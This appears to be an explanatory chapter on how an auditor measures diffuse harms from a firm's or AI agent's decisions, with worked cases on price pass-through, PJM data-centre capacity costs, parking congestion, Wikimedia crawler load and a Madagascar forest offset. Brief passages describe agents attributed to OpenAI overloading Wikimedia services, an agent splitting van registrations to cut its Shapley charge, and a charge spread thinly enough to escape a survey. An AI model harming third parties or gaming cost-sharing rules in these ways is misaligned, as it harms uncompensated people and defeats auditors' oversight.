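The share of a single parcel firm's costs that reaches investors and workers elsewhere is far too small to measure, and an auditor would reasonably leave it out. It becomes relevant if the agents of many firms adopt the same practice. If most carriers in a country added a charge to each parcel to fund compensation, online shops would face higher delivery costs, and some would hire fewer packers. A packer who lost her job might never have sent a parcel or lived near a depot.

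### Estimating pass-through from what happened

The auditor can use the formulas to decide what to look for, but textbook elasticities aren't a reliable way to predict the answer. Benzarti reviews two decades of research on consumption and payroll taxes and finds that the results often contradict the standard model. In that model, consumers and firms share a tax change in the same proportions whether the tax rises or falls. The data show that consumers mostly bear increases in value-added tax, while firms mostly keep the benefit of cuts. Some studies find that this difference persists a decade later. If the parcel firm stopped paying the households, its customers might therefore keep paying the extra 3 cents.

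Who hands over the money can also matter, particularly when people don't notice a tax. Customers who compare posted prices and overlook a surcharge added at the end will respond less to it, so the firm can recover more of its costs through the surcharge than the formula suggests.

A more reliable method is to turn the comparison with other carriers into an estimate, using similar firms that had no new cost:

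pass-through = (change in the firm's price − change in the comparison price) / change in the firm's cost per unit

With the earlier figure of a 1-cent rise at other carriers, the parcel firm's pass-through would be (3 − 1)/4.8, or about 0.42, and its customers would have lost $10,000 because of the payment. This is a difference-in-differences estimate, which assumes that without the payment, the firm's price would have changed by the same amount as the other carriers' prices.

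Benzarti describes a case from Finland, where the government cut the value-added tax on hairdressing by 14 percentage points in 2007. Beauty salons, which have similar costs and customers, didn't get the cut. The economist Tuomas Kosonen compared the two and estimated that about half of the cut reached customers through lower prices.

A study of French restaurants also traced the money on the firms' side. The government had cut restaurants' value-added tax by 9 percentage points and wanted owners, workers and customers to benefit equally. Customers got about 13 per cent of the benefit and owners about 55 per cent. The rest went to workers and to suppliers, who raised their prices. A researcher who looked only at menu prices would have found the customers' share but might have assumed that owners kept the rest.

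The comparison fails if the parcel firm's rivals respond to its price increase. The increase weakens the competition they face, so they may raise their own prices a little. Subtracting their increase would then make the pass-through look too small. It would also hide a further loss to the rivals' customers, who would be paying more because of a payment their carriers never made.

An event study checks the comparison by tracking the outcome for several periods before and after a dated change. If the outcome for the affected firms was already diverging from that of the others before the change, something else was probably affecting it.

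Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch (2018) used this method in *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?* to measure how much of a business tax falls on workers. German municipalities set their own rate of local business tax, but federal law sets which firms owe it and on what income. Every year some municipalities change their rates while their neighbours do not. The researchers matched these rates to pay records for firms in 3,522 municipalities, which gave them 6,802 tax changes to study. Almost all were increases, by 0.9 percentage points on average.

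Wages in the affected firms moved like wages elsewhere in the same state before a tax increase, then fell behind afterwards. Local output and unemployment did not move unusually before the increases, so a local slump is unlikely to explain the result. For every 1 per cent fall in the share of profit a firm kept after local tax, wages fell by 0.39 per cent. Fuest and colleagues calculated from this that workers bore 51 per cent of the tax burden.

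Even with this much data, the standard error is 17 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 17 and 84 per cent. The estimate fell to 29 per cent when the researchers adjusted only for nationwide changes from year to year, and returned to 50 per cent when they compared firms within the same commuting area. The second comparison is more convincing because firms in one area share a labour market. The evidence seems strong that workers bear some share, but not that they bear exactly half.

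An average can also hide differences in who is affected. Wages responded more to the tax in profitable firms and in firms that bargained directly with a union, where there was more to share. They hardly responded in very large firms, foreign-owned firms and firms with sites in several municipalities, probably because those firms could move profits elsewhere. Women, young workers and people with few qualifications lost the most. The study doesn't cover firms that closed or never opened because of the tax.

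The workers' wages grew more slowly, but very few had their pay cut. At the average tax rate in the study, an increase of 0.9 percentage points would leave a worker on €2,733 a month with about €12 a month less than she would otherwise have had. This loss wouldn't appear on her payslips, so an auditor who checked only for pay cuts at the parcel firm could miss a loss of the same kind.

Good studies of the same event can disagree, as they do about who bore the US tariffs of 2025. In *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (2026), Mary Amiti and colleagues compared import prices over twelve-month periods and separated the tariffs' effect from other price changes. According to ITIF (2026), they found that US importers bore 94 per cent of the burden in the first eight months of the year and 86 per cent by November. In *Americaʼs Own Goal* (2026), Hinz, Lohmann and colleagues used data on more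 than 25 million shipments and event studies of sudden tariff increases on Brazil and India to estimate the American share at 96 per cent. But the Tax Foundation reports that the trade economist Caroline Freund estimated the American share at only 53 per cent.

The answer also depends on where in the supply chain one measures. James (2026), in *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York finding that about 26 per cent of the 2025 tariff increase reached consumer prices. American firms apparently absorbed much of what importers paid. Reading "Americans bore 94 per cent" as a statement about shoppers would therefore overstate their loss considerably. Similarly, if online shops send most of the parcel firm's parcels, some of the $15,000 may fall on the shops and some on their customers.

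### Why asking the customers won't work

The auditor might more directly survey the firm's customers and a similar group who use other carriers, and see whether the firm's customers are paying more. She is looking for a difference of 75 cents a year. What people spend on parcels varies by much more than that, and the more it varies, the more people she needs to survey.

Suppose yearly spending has a standard deviation of $60, which is a usual measure of how far people are from the average. Researchers commonly want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

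n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (60 / 0.75)² ≈ 100,000

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The ratio 60/0.75 is 80, and because the formula squares it, detecting a loss half as large would require four times as many people.

The parcel firm has only 20,000 customers. Even if the auditor surveyed all of them and 20,000 other people, and everyone answered accurately, she would have about a one in four chance of detecting the loss. She would most likely report no significant difference, and the firm could quote her. An agent that spreads a charge over enough people can therefore go undetected in such a survey without hiding anything.

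The survey could even show lower spending when customers are worse off. With an elasticity of 1.8, customers respond to a price rise of 0.5 per cent by sending 0.9 per cent fewer parcels. Their average spending falls by about 60 cents a year, although they are 75 cents worse off.

Asking people whether they feel worse off is no better, since hardly anyone remembers what a parcel cost last spring. The households near the depot are much easier to survey, because each lost $500 and people notice when vans wake them at two in the morning. Complaints and surveys therefore tend to find people the firm has probably already paid.

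The posted price has none of this noise. It rose from $6.00 to $6.03, and everyone who sends a parcel pays 3 cents more, so the auditor doesn't need to sample anyone. If the agent quotes each customer a different price, the auditor can use the sales log instead.

She still has to estimate the baseline price from the comparison with other carriers, and each cent of error in that price changes her estimate of the customers' loss by $5,000.

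## Who pays when data centres raise electricity prices

AI companies face the parcel auditor's problem on a much larger scale. They train and run their models in data centres, which can use enough electricity to change its price across a region. In 2026 several of these companies promised that households would not bear the cost. Managers made these decisions, not AI agents, but the case includes a real attempt to measure a price effect spread over millions of people, and one company has promised to pay for its share of the effect.

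### What the companies promised

In February 2026 Anthropic said it would cover the electricity price increases that its data centres cause for consumers. A centre can raise prices because connecting it requires new power lines or substations, and because its demand reduces spare supply. Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its centres and to work to bring new power generation online to match their needs. Until that generation was running, it would work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover demand-driven price effects". The promise applies directly to centres that Anthropic develops with partners. For capacity it rents in existing centres, Anthropic said only that it was exploring what to do.

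On 4 March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI accepted the Ratepayer Protection Pledge (a ratepayer is anyone who pays a utility bill). According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), they guarantee that data centres' energy needs "will not increase household electricity costs". They commit to build, bring or buy the generation they need, pay for upgrades to the power lines that serve them, and negotiate separate rates that they will pay "whether they use the electricity or not". The American Public Power Association reports that the generation has to be "new or otherwise additive", which matters because a company that bought the output of an existing power station would leave less electricity for everyone else.

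The proclamation describes how the companies will keep prices from rising, but not what they owe customers if prices rise anyway, so it has nothing like Anthropic's "estimate and cover". Prices could easily rise, because data centres are quicker to build than power stations. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, notes that a centre can open within two to three years, while many new gas plants can't start before 2030.

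### How a capacity auction sets the price

The best estimates of the price effect come from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale electricity markets for about 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Besides electricity, PJM buys capacity, a commitment from a power station to be available when the grid needs it. It normally holds the capacity auction about three years before the delivery year, which starts in June.

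PJM begins by forecasting the highest demand of that year. Utilities report any large new customers they expect, and most data-centre demand enters the forecast this way. PJM then adds a reserve, currently 20 per cent, to get its capacity requirement. It also draws a demand curve, which sets the price it will pay for each quantity. On the curve that Lahvis and colleagues describe, the price is at its maximum when PJM can buy only 99 per cent of the requirement. It falls to half the maximum at 101.5 per cent and to zero at 106 per cent. Suppliers submit offers, and PJM accepts them, cheapest first, until they meet the curve. Every accepted supplier receives the same price.

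A small increase in forecast demand can be very expensive because the curve is steep and the price applies to all the capacity. Capacity cost $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 and $269.92 for 2025/26.

### Running the auction again without data centres

Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, estimates the effect of data centres on each auction by removing their demand from the forecast, keeping suppliers' offers the same, and recalculating the cost. This is an inaction baseline, in the terms used earlier.

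For 2027/28, Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) puts the difference at about $6.5 billion. The auction cost $16.4 billion, so without data centres it would have cost $9.9 billion. One can express the difference as a percentage of either total:

$6.498 billion / $9.914 billion = 65.5 per cent

$6.498 billion / $16.412 billion = 39.6 per cent

Data centres therefore raised the cost by 65.5 per cent and account for about 40 per cent of the resulting total. A percentage increase is easy to confuse with a share of the total. Utility Dive reported that without a temporary cap on prices, the auction would have cost "$9.9 billion, or 38%" more, but $9.9 billion is 38 per cent of the higher, uncapped total. Monitoring Analytics calculates that the auction would have cost 60.4 per cent more.

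Customers got very little extra capacity for the money. Lahvis and colleagues point out that data centres raised the amount of capacity bought by 1.0 per cent. That extra capacity cost roughly $160 million. Customers paid the other $6.3 billion or so in higher prices for capacity that PJM would have bought anyway.

The next auction, in July 2026, also cost $16.4 billion. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of it. Over four auctions, he attributed $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total to them.

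| Delivery year | Total cost | Due to data centres | Share of total | Rise over cost without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% | 174% |
| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% | 82% |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% | 65.5% |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% | 62% |
| All four | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% | 86% |

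The amount attributable to data centres fell from year to year. Over the same period, Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) shows their demand growing from 7,927 megawatts in the 2025/26 auction to 17,071 in the 2027/28 auction. The price cap that PJM agreed with the governor of Pennsylvania, which applied from 2026/27, explains much of the fall. Without it, according to Lahvis and colleagues, data centres would have raised the cost of the 2027/28 auction by 283 per cent.

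The cap doesn't remove the shortage. PJM bought about 6,500 megawatts less than it required for 2027/28, and 6,831 less for 2028/29. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) explains that such a shortage means running the grid with smaller reserves and more risk. Customers may therefore also face a higher chance of power cuts, which an estimate of capacity charges leaves out.

### Paying for centres that nobody has built

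About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 came from data centres that didn't exist at the time of the auction. They made up 13,018 of the 17,071 megawatts in the forecast. Customers will start paying for that capacity in June 2027, whether or not the centres have opened.

Some planned data centres probably won't be built. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that as much as half of the large centres announced for 2026 might never be built. Forecasts can be too high or too low. In summer 2025, the large additions that utilities had forecast did not appear in three of PJM's zones, while two other zones exceeded their forecasts by 12 and 14 per cent. PJM has since tightened its rules, so that a large project generally has to make a financial commitment before PJM counts it as firm demand.

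A company that plans a data centre and then cancels it may already have raised electricity prices for a year or more. Anthropic's promise covers price effects "from our data centers", but it is unclear whether a cancelled project would count.

### What the estimate holds fixed

The recalculation changes demand but not supply. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) describes the approach as holding everything else constant, and treats the results as estimates. But supply can respond to prices, so if prices had stayed low, some old power stations might have closed, and the price without data centres would have been higher than the monitor calculates. PJM made a similar objection to some of the monitor's earlier recalculations. Its spokesman told Utility Dive in 2024 that it was "not credible" that much lower prices would have attracted the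 investment the grid needed.

Holding supply fixed seems reasonable for a single auction. Even at the maximum price, the July 2026 auction attracted only 525 megawatts from new and upgraded power stations, so a lower price could not have reduced new supply by much. The assumption is weaker over four auctions, because owners would have had years to close plants. In a passage quoted by RTO Insider, the monitor accepts that supply might eventually have become tight without data centres, though more slowly.

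PJM blames the 2027/28 shortfall on supply-chain problems as well as data centres. If manufacturers had delivered gas turbines faster, the same new demand might have raised prices much less. This doesn't make the monitor's estimate wrong, since prices would still have been lower without the centres. But someone could recalculate the auction with faster turbine deliveries and attribute many of the same dollars to the manufacturers, so the two estimates could add up to more than the whole increase.

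The $6.5 billion is also more than other customers lose, because data centres pay capacity charges too. PJM's figures imply a forecast peak of about 164,600 megawatts for 2027/28, of which data centres account for roughly 10 per cent. If they all open and pay in proportion to their demand, they will pay $1.7 billion of the $16.4 billion. Other customers will pay $14.7 billion instead of $9.9 billion, a loss of $4.8 billion. If none of the unbuilt centres opens, the existing ones will pay about $0.4 billion, and other customers will lose more, about $6.1 billion.

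### Who gains, and what reaches household bills

In the parcel example, the owner received the extra $15,000 that customers paid. When data centres raise electricity prices, the extra money goes to the owners of power stations, which Monitoring Analytics calls a "massive wealth transfer". Anthropic has promised to cover these price effects, and the companies that signed the Pledge have guaranteed that households won't bear them. A company that keeps its promise will therefore have to repay money it never received. If price effects don't count as harms, it might owe nothing without that promise.

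Retail suppliers buy capacity through PJM and recover the cost from their customers. Lahvis and colleagues describe customers in New Jersey as fully exposed to PJM's prices. Spread over all the electricity used in the region in 2025, $6.5 billion comes to about $8 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay roughly $80 more. The actual increase will vary because some suppliers own power stations or signed contracts at older prices, which is why PJM warns that the auction total isn't the total cost to customers.

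Capacity costs explain only part of recent bill increases. Average bills in New Jersey rose by 17 to 20 per cent in 2025. Across PJM, the wholesale cost of power rose by $27.15 per megawatt-hour that year, with capacity accounting for $9.48 and energy for $16.69. More than half of the increase in energy prices came from fuel and similar costs. However, Bowring says that data centres have also raised energy and transmission costs, which the auction estimates don't include.

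### Dividing the total among companies

A company that wants to cover its own effect on electricity prices needs to know its share of the regional total. Suppose a company accounts for 1,000 of the 17,071 megawatts in the forecast for 2027/28. The amount it would pay depends heavily on the method used to calculate its share of the price effect.

| Method | Company's part |
|---|---|
| Divide $6.5 billion by megawatts | $380 million |
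| Charge unbuilt centres $6.2 billion, if the company's are unbuilt | $480 million |
| Charge existing centres the remaining $0.3 billion, if the company's already exist | about $70 million |
| Rerun the auction without this company alone | about zero |

The last result follows from the shortage. PJM was about 6,500 megawatts short. Without this company it would still have been more than 5,000 short, and the price would still have reached the cap. Other customers would have paid about $100 million more, because the company would no longer have paid its share of the same total. Every company of this size could truthfully say that its own centres had not raised the price, an excuse much like the one Parfit's torturers could make, even though the centres together added $6.5 billion.

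An honest estimate therefore has to start from the data centres' combined effect on prices and divide it among them. Dividing it in proportion to megawatts is simple and accounts for the whole increase. Charging unbuilt centres for most of the increase treats existing ones as part of the baseline, even though both need capacity in the same year. The companies also have to agree on one method, or each could choose the one that gives it the smallest bill. They would need a rule for rented centres too, because the owner and the tenant might otherwise each leave the payment to the other.

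Monitoring Analytics proposes to avoid the division. PJM would run its normal auction without data centres, then hold a separate auction in which data centres buy capacity only from new power stations. Each centre would sign a 15-year contract with a generator, and no other customer would be liable if either failed. Bowring, who thinks the Pledge cannot be kept under PJM's current rules, told Utility Dive that this was the only way to keep it. But the American Public Power Association reports that when the monitor earlier proposed that new centres bring their own generation, it acknowledged that the effect of existing centres would remain.

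### Can new demand lower bills?

Klaus and MacCarthy recall that, until recently, supporters of data centres claimed that new centres would lower electricity rates. This can happen because much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its network and sells 1,000 gigawatt-hours, an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre buys another 250 gigawatt-hours. If connecting and serving it adds $10 million a year to the utility's costs, the average falls to 8.8 cents. If it adds $40 million, the average rises to 11.2 cents. The break-even point is $25 million, where the new customer costs as much per kilowatt-hour as the existing ones.

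PJM's transmission costs suggest how large the benefit might be. They came to $15.0 billion in 2025, or $18.53 per megawatt-hour. If electricity use had stayed at its 2024 level, the same total would have been $19.16 per megawatt-hour. Growth in demand therefore saved customers at most about 63 cents per megawatt-hour, and less if it caused any of the spending. Not all of that growth came from data centres. The saving is small compared with an increase in capacity costs of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2027/28, though it would add up if demand kept growing faster than spending.

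The balance could be better in places where power stations and lines have plenty of spare capacity. It could also differ between customers of the same utility, so a lower average rate doesn't prove that nobody's bill went up.

### Promises compared with enforceable terms

The Pledge is voluntary and creates no new legal mandate, as Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* points out. Klaus and MacCarthy argue that making it enforceable is mainly a job for the states, which regulate retail rates. Members of Congress have introduced bills with similar terms.

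In November 2025 Virginia's regulator set enforceable terms for customers that demand 25 megawatts or more by creating a separate class for them. These customers must pay at least 85 per cent of their contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60 per cent of their generation costs, even if they use less. For example, a data centre that contracts for 100 megawatts and uses 20 must still pay for at least 85 megawatts of transmission and distribution capacity and 60 megawatts of generation. Contracts last at least 14 years, and customers must provide collateral in case they leave early. Ohio requires large new customers to reimburse the utility for all of its build-out costs.

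Virginia's rule is weaker than the Pledge on unused power, because the Pledge commits companies to pay the agreed rates whether or not they use the electricity. But Virginia can collect the payments its rule requires, and customers can't withdraw from the rule when their business plans change.

Neither state's rule deals with the regional price effect. PJM includes a data centre planned in Virginia in its forecast, which can raise the price of capacity in New Jersey, but the centre's payments to a Virginia utility don't compensate a household in Newark. The rules work well for costs that a utility can bill directly. Unless PJM changes its auction, customers' only protection against the $6.5 billion is the companies' promises.

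As of early October 2026, neither Anthropic nor any of the seven companies that signed the Pledge appears to have published an estimate of its own effect on prices or a record of repaying customers for it. Customers began paying for the 2026/27 delivery year in June, and the monitor attributes $7.3 billion of that year's capacity costs to data centres.

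## Measuring losses to shared resources

PJM's customers receive bills that show what they pay, but a driver who circles the block because a parcel van is standing in the loading bay pays nobody, so no receipt records his loss. If he works for a shop, his employer may pay him for the lost time, but nothing in the shop's payroll connects that time with the parcel firm. The firm's books show only that it stopped paying $5,000 a year in rent for the yard. To find out what other drivers lost, the auditor has to measure what happened at the bays.

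### What one more user costs the others

Suppose N drivers use the bays, and each loses d(N) minutes a year looking for a space. Together they lose N × d(N) minutes. If one more driver joins them, the total becomes (N + 1) × d(N + 1), which is an increase of

d(N + 1) + N × [d(N + 1) − d(N)]

The newcomer bears d(N + 1), the time he spends looking. The other drivers bear the rest, which is their number times the rise in each one's delay. The newcomer has no reason to consider this added delay, so people tend to use a free road or parking bay more than they would if they had to pay for the delay they cause.

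The parcel firm adds several vans at once, but the calculation is the same. The vans cost each of the 6,000 other users $1.50 a year, or $9,000 in all. At $18 an hour, $1.50 is five minutes of time. For a driver who stops at the bays 100 times a year, that averages three seconds a stop, but more likely he finds the bays full one extra time a year and spends five minutes circling.

When customers pay 3 cents more for a parcel, the owner receives the money, but nobody receives the drivers' lost time. The owner saves $5,000 and the drivers lose $9,000, so moving the vans fails even the Kaldor-Hicks test. If the city had charged the firm $9,000 a year for the bays, the agent would have kept the yard.

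### When a resource is almost full

The same van can cost other drivers almost nothing on a quiet street and a great deal on a busy one. Consider a loading point that can serve 60 vehicles an hour on average, where vehicles arrive at random and take varying times to unload. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a driver spends there, including the wait, is

minutes per vehicle = 60 / (60 − arrivals per hour)

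| Arrivals an hour | Time each driver spends | Added by one more arrival an hour | Total added for the others, every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 4 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 45 | 4 minutes | 17 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 54 | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 57 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 9 hours 30 minutes |

An auditor who visited when 30 vehicles an hour were arriving would conclude that one more did no harm. At 57 an hour, an extra vehicle does the others about 275 times as much harm as it does at 30. The auditor therefore needs to measure at the busiest times, when most of the loss probably occurs.

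### Crawlers on Wikimedia's servers

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reached a limit of this kind in December 2024, when the former US president Jimmy Carter died (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). His English Wikipedia page received more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled the normal network traffic. For about an hour, a few of the foundation's internet connections filled up, and pages loaded slowly for some readers.

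The foundation expects surges like this and has capacity for them. However, the bandwidth used to download images and video grew by 50 per cent between January 2024 and the spring of 2025. Mueller and colleagues attribute the growth mostly to crawlers, which are programs that automatically copy pages and files. These crawlers were largely collecting training data for AI models.

Crawlers can do harm that nobody sees on an ordinary day. In an invented example, the connections can carry 110 units of traffic, readers normally use 40 and crawlers use 20, so almost half the capacity is free. The video adds 60 units, which brings the total to 120, and pages slow down. Without the crawlers, the total would have been 100 and readers would not have noticed anything.

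Crawlers also cost the foundation money when there is no surge. The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers and fetches the rest from a core data centre, which uses more resources. People mostly read the same popular pages, while crawlers copy everything. According to Mueller and colleagues, bots account for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. On average, a bot's page view produces about 3.4 times as much of this traffic as a person's. An auditor who split the cost in proportion to page views would undercharge the crawlers.

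Donors pay for Wikipedia's servers. Daily Dot's *It’s really not fair* quotes the site's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, complaining that "our donors aren't donating to subsidize Sam Altman", the head of OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation's posts about crawlers give percentages of traffic but no dollar amounts.

Even counting users is difficult. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) explains that many bots now imitate web browsers and send requests through people's home internet connections, using networks that can include hundreds of millions of addresses. The foundation was blocking or slowing about 25 per cent of all automated requests, up to billions a day, because they came from crawlers that broke its rules. When it improved its detection in 2025, it found that bots posing as people had caused some unusual traffic in May and June. Comparing human traffic before and after such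 an update requires applying the new method to both periods.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (October 2026) attributes millions of automated requests to agents that it believes OpenAI operated. The agents also crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a public search service for Wikidata, a free database of facts. The foundation says this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of that service in May. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which cites the foundation's incident log, half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old.

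*OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard, goes further, saying the agents' activity seemed to have triggered the disruption. The published totals don't establish that. A few million requests spread over months would be trivial beside the billions the foundation already turned away or slowed, but several hundred thousand database queries in one afternoon could be significant. To estimate the agents' share of the damage, one would need to know how many queries they sent during the outage, how many everyone else sent, and how many the service could answer. OpenAI said it was working with the foundation to analyse the activity.

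The foundation may be partly responsible for the general load. HaeB, a Wikipedia editor, pointed out in a comment on the 2025 article that the foundation had offered no public bulk download of its media files for more than a decade, so people who wanted the whole collection had no way to get it that put less load on its servers. Mueller replied that crawlers also copy material that is available in bulk, because their operators prefer tools that work on any website. If she is right, a bulk download would have helped researchers but made little difference to the load from companies.

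### Dividing a loss that several users cause together

Many companies run crawlers, so an estimate of the total damage doesn't determine what each owes. In a smaller invented case, a street has room for three more vehicles at nine in the morning. The parcel firm sends two vans, a furniture shop sends two and a bakery sends one. Whenever more than three arrive, they block the street, which costs other drivers $600 a year.

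One could ask, for each firm, whether the street would still be blocked without it. Without the parcel firm, three vehicles arrive and the street stays clear, so the firm owes the full $600. The same is true of the furniture shop. Without the bakery, four vehicles still arrive and block the street, so the bakery owes nothing. The charges total $1,200, twice the loss. The same test gave a single data-centre company a share of about zero, so charges set by removing one user at a time can add up to more or less than the loss.

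The Shapley value avoids this problem. It is a firm's average charge across every order in which the firms could arrive, with the $600 charged each time to the firm whose vehicles block the street. Of the six possible orders, the parcel firm blocks the street in three, the furniture shop in the other three, and the bakery in none.

| Method | Parcel firm | Furniture shop | Bakery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
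| Remove one firm at a time | $600 | $600 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Shapley value | $300 | $300 | $0 | $600 |
| In proportion to vehicles | $240 | $240 | $120 | $600 |

Shapley shares always add up to the total loss, but an agent can manipulate them. If the parcel firm registers its two vans to separate companies, each company owes $100, and the firm's bill falls from $300 to $200. The bakery now owes $100, although it has changed nothing. A charge proportional to the number of vehicles stays the same when the vans are split, and it is much easier to calculate for thousands of users. The auditor should count only use at times when the resource is full, so that a firm that unloads at midnight isn't charged for the jam at nine.

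The auditor's baseline determines who is assigned a share of the loss. Regular drivers also fill up the street, but if the baseline is the firm carrying on as before, they are assigned none of it because they were already there.

### From seconds at the kerb to dollars a person

To estimate what the other drivers lost, the auditor defines the resource, lists its users and takes a physical measurement before and after the change. She takes the same measurement at a similar place that the change didn't affect, then converts the difference into money.

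Suppose 6,000 other drivers make 600,000 stops a year at the bays. After the vans arrive, the average time to find a space rises from 60 to 65 seconds. On a similar street across town it rises from 50 to 52 seconds, so she attributes the remaining 3 seconds to the vans:

600,000 stops × 3 seconds = 500 hours

500 hours × $18 = $9,000, or $1.50 for each driver

The list of users is likely to be incomplete. If the auditor counts only the drivers she sees in the bays, she misses those who gave up and now park further away, and they may have lost the most. She can also define the resource too broadly. If she measures all the parking in town, a serious shortage on one street will hardly change the average.

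Often nobody timed anything before the change, so the auditor may have to use records kept for another purpose, such as parking-meter data or the location history of delivery vehicles. The parcel agent plans routes, so it probably has such a history, and the auditor should ask for it before the firm deletes it.

The auditor's $9,000 estimate is too low if the vans pushed drivers onto the comparison street. Search time there rose by 2 seconds. If displaced drivers caused 1 of those seconds, she should have subtracted only the other. The vans' effect at the bays would then be 4 seconds a stop and the loss $12,000, and she would still have to add what drivers lost on the comparison street. Her $9,000 is right only if that street is too far away for anyone to have moved there.

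Individual losses can also differ widely from the average. A courier who stops at the bays 2,000 times a year loses 100 minutes, or $30 at the same hourly rate, while someone who stops there ten times loses 15 cents. The auditor can use the average to estimate the total, but a payment of $1.50 to everyone would leave the courier $28.50 worse off. The hourly rate varies too, since a plumber who could have spent the time with a paying customer loses more than $18 an hour.

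### The forest around the Ambatovy mine

Drivers' time has a rough market price, but the use of a forest by people who live partly outside the cash economy is harder to value. The Ambatovy nickel mine in eastern Madagascar is an example. The mine and its pipeline were to destroy 2,065 hectares of natural forest. To make up for this, the company set out to protect other forest, nearby and at Ankerana, 70 km to the east, which it argued local people would otherwise have cleared. This biodiversity offset aimed for "no net loss" of biodiversity, a rule much like the parcel firm's but for species instead of people.

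Protecting the forest meant stopping people from hunting, mining for gold, grazing animals, collecting wood or wild foods, and clearing land there for crops. To compensate them, Ambatovy offered seedlings, livestock, fertiliser and training. The company had said it would put a dollar value on local losses and provide compensation options.

Bidaud, Schreckenberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Sweet and the Bitter*, studied the offset's effects in 2014 and 2015. They held interviews and group discussions at four sites and surveyed 170 households at three of them, some in village centres and others in hamlets near the forest. Each household arranged pictures and coloured arrows to show how the offset had affected it. The researchers didn't ask for dollar amounts because incomes there vary and are hard to estimate.

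About 85 per cent reported a negative effect on their own household, although 52 per cent thought the offset was good for Madagascar as a whole. The aid often helped those who received it. Of the 77 people who got animals, tools or seedlings, 57 per cent had already benefited and another 28 per cent thought they might later. But it didn't reliably reach the people who had lost the most. People in the hamlets near the forest were more likely than those in the village centres to have paid fines for breaking the restrictions (21 per cent compared with 4 per cent), but less likely to have received donations (40 per cent compared with 50 per cent).

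The best predictor of aid was membership of the local forest management association, especially its committee. How much a household depended on the forest mostly made no difference, and households that did more slash-and-burn farming were, if anything, less likely to get help. The aid also arrived late, because the restrictions applied at once but fruit trees take years to bear. Some people had to take casual work in the meantime to feed themselves.

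The survey has no comparison site and no measurements from before the offset began, so it can't separate the effect of the restrictions from everything else that changed. People who hoped for more aid also had a reason to emphasize their losses. But that incentive doesn't easily explain why fines and donations went to different places, which is the stronger evidence that the compensation didn't reach the people it was meant for.

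Some officials and experts told Bidaud and colleagues that the company owed nothing, because much of what people did in the forest was already illegal. The researchers replied that if the law was already protecting the forest, the offset saved nothing. To save any forest, the offset must have stopped people from using it, and those people bore a loss.

Bangor University reports that a later independent evaluation, led by its researchers, found the mine was on track to make up for the forest it had destroyed. Mongabay (2022) adds that there wasn't enough data to tell what had happened to the species living there. Simon Willcock, one of the researchers, acknowledges in *Madagascar’s Ambatovy mine on track to deliver ‘no net loss’* that protecting the forest may have harmed local people. Measuring only hectares can therefore show no net loss even when the people who gave up the forest remain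 uncompensated.

### Damage that moves elsewhere

A farmer who can no longer clear land inside a protected forest may clear land elsewhere, which researchers who study carbon offsets call leakage. Leakage matters for the forest corridor that includes Ankerana, which is also a pilot project for selling carbon savings. *Who bears the cost of forest conservation?* reports that more than 60,000 people live in about 450 villages around the protected area there, and that most depend on slash-and-burn farming and wild products.

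Researchers can estimate leakage by measuring clearing in a belt of forest around the project. Suppose a project prevents 100 hectares of clearing a year, and the belt loses 30 hectares more than similar forest far away. Leakage is 30 per cent, and the real saving is 70 hectares. If a researcher instead used the belt as her comparison site, with the same amount of forest in each, she would report a saving of 130 hectares because the belt's extra losses would make the project look better.

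A belt can't capture leakage through markets. If a project takes a small quantity of timber off the market, the price rises and other landowners cut more. The share of the missing timber that they replace follows the same formula as pass-through in a competitive market:

share replaced = εS / (εS + εD)

If other landowners can easily cut more and buyers won't buy less timber, nearly all the cutting moves elsewhere. Estimating the resulting carbon losses also requires accounting for differences in how much carbon each forest loses per log.

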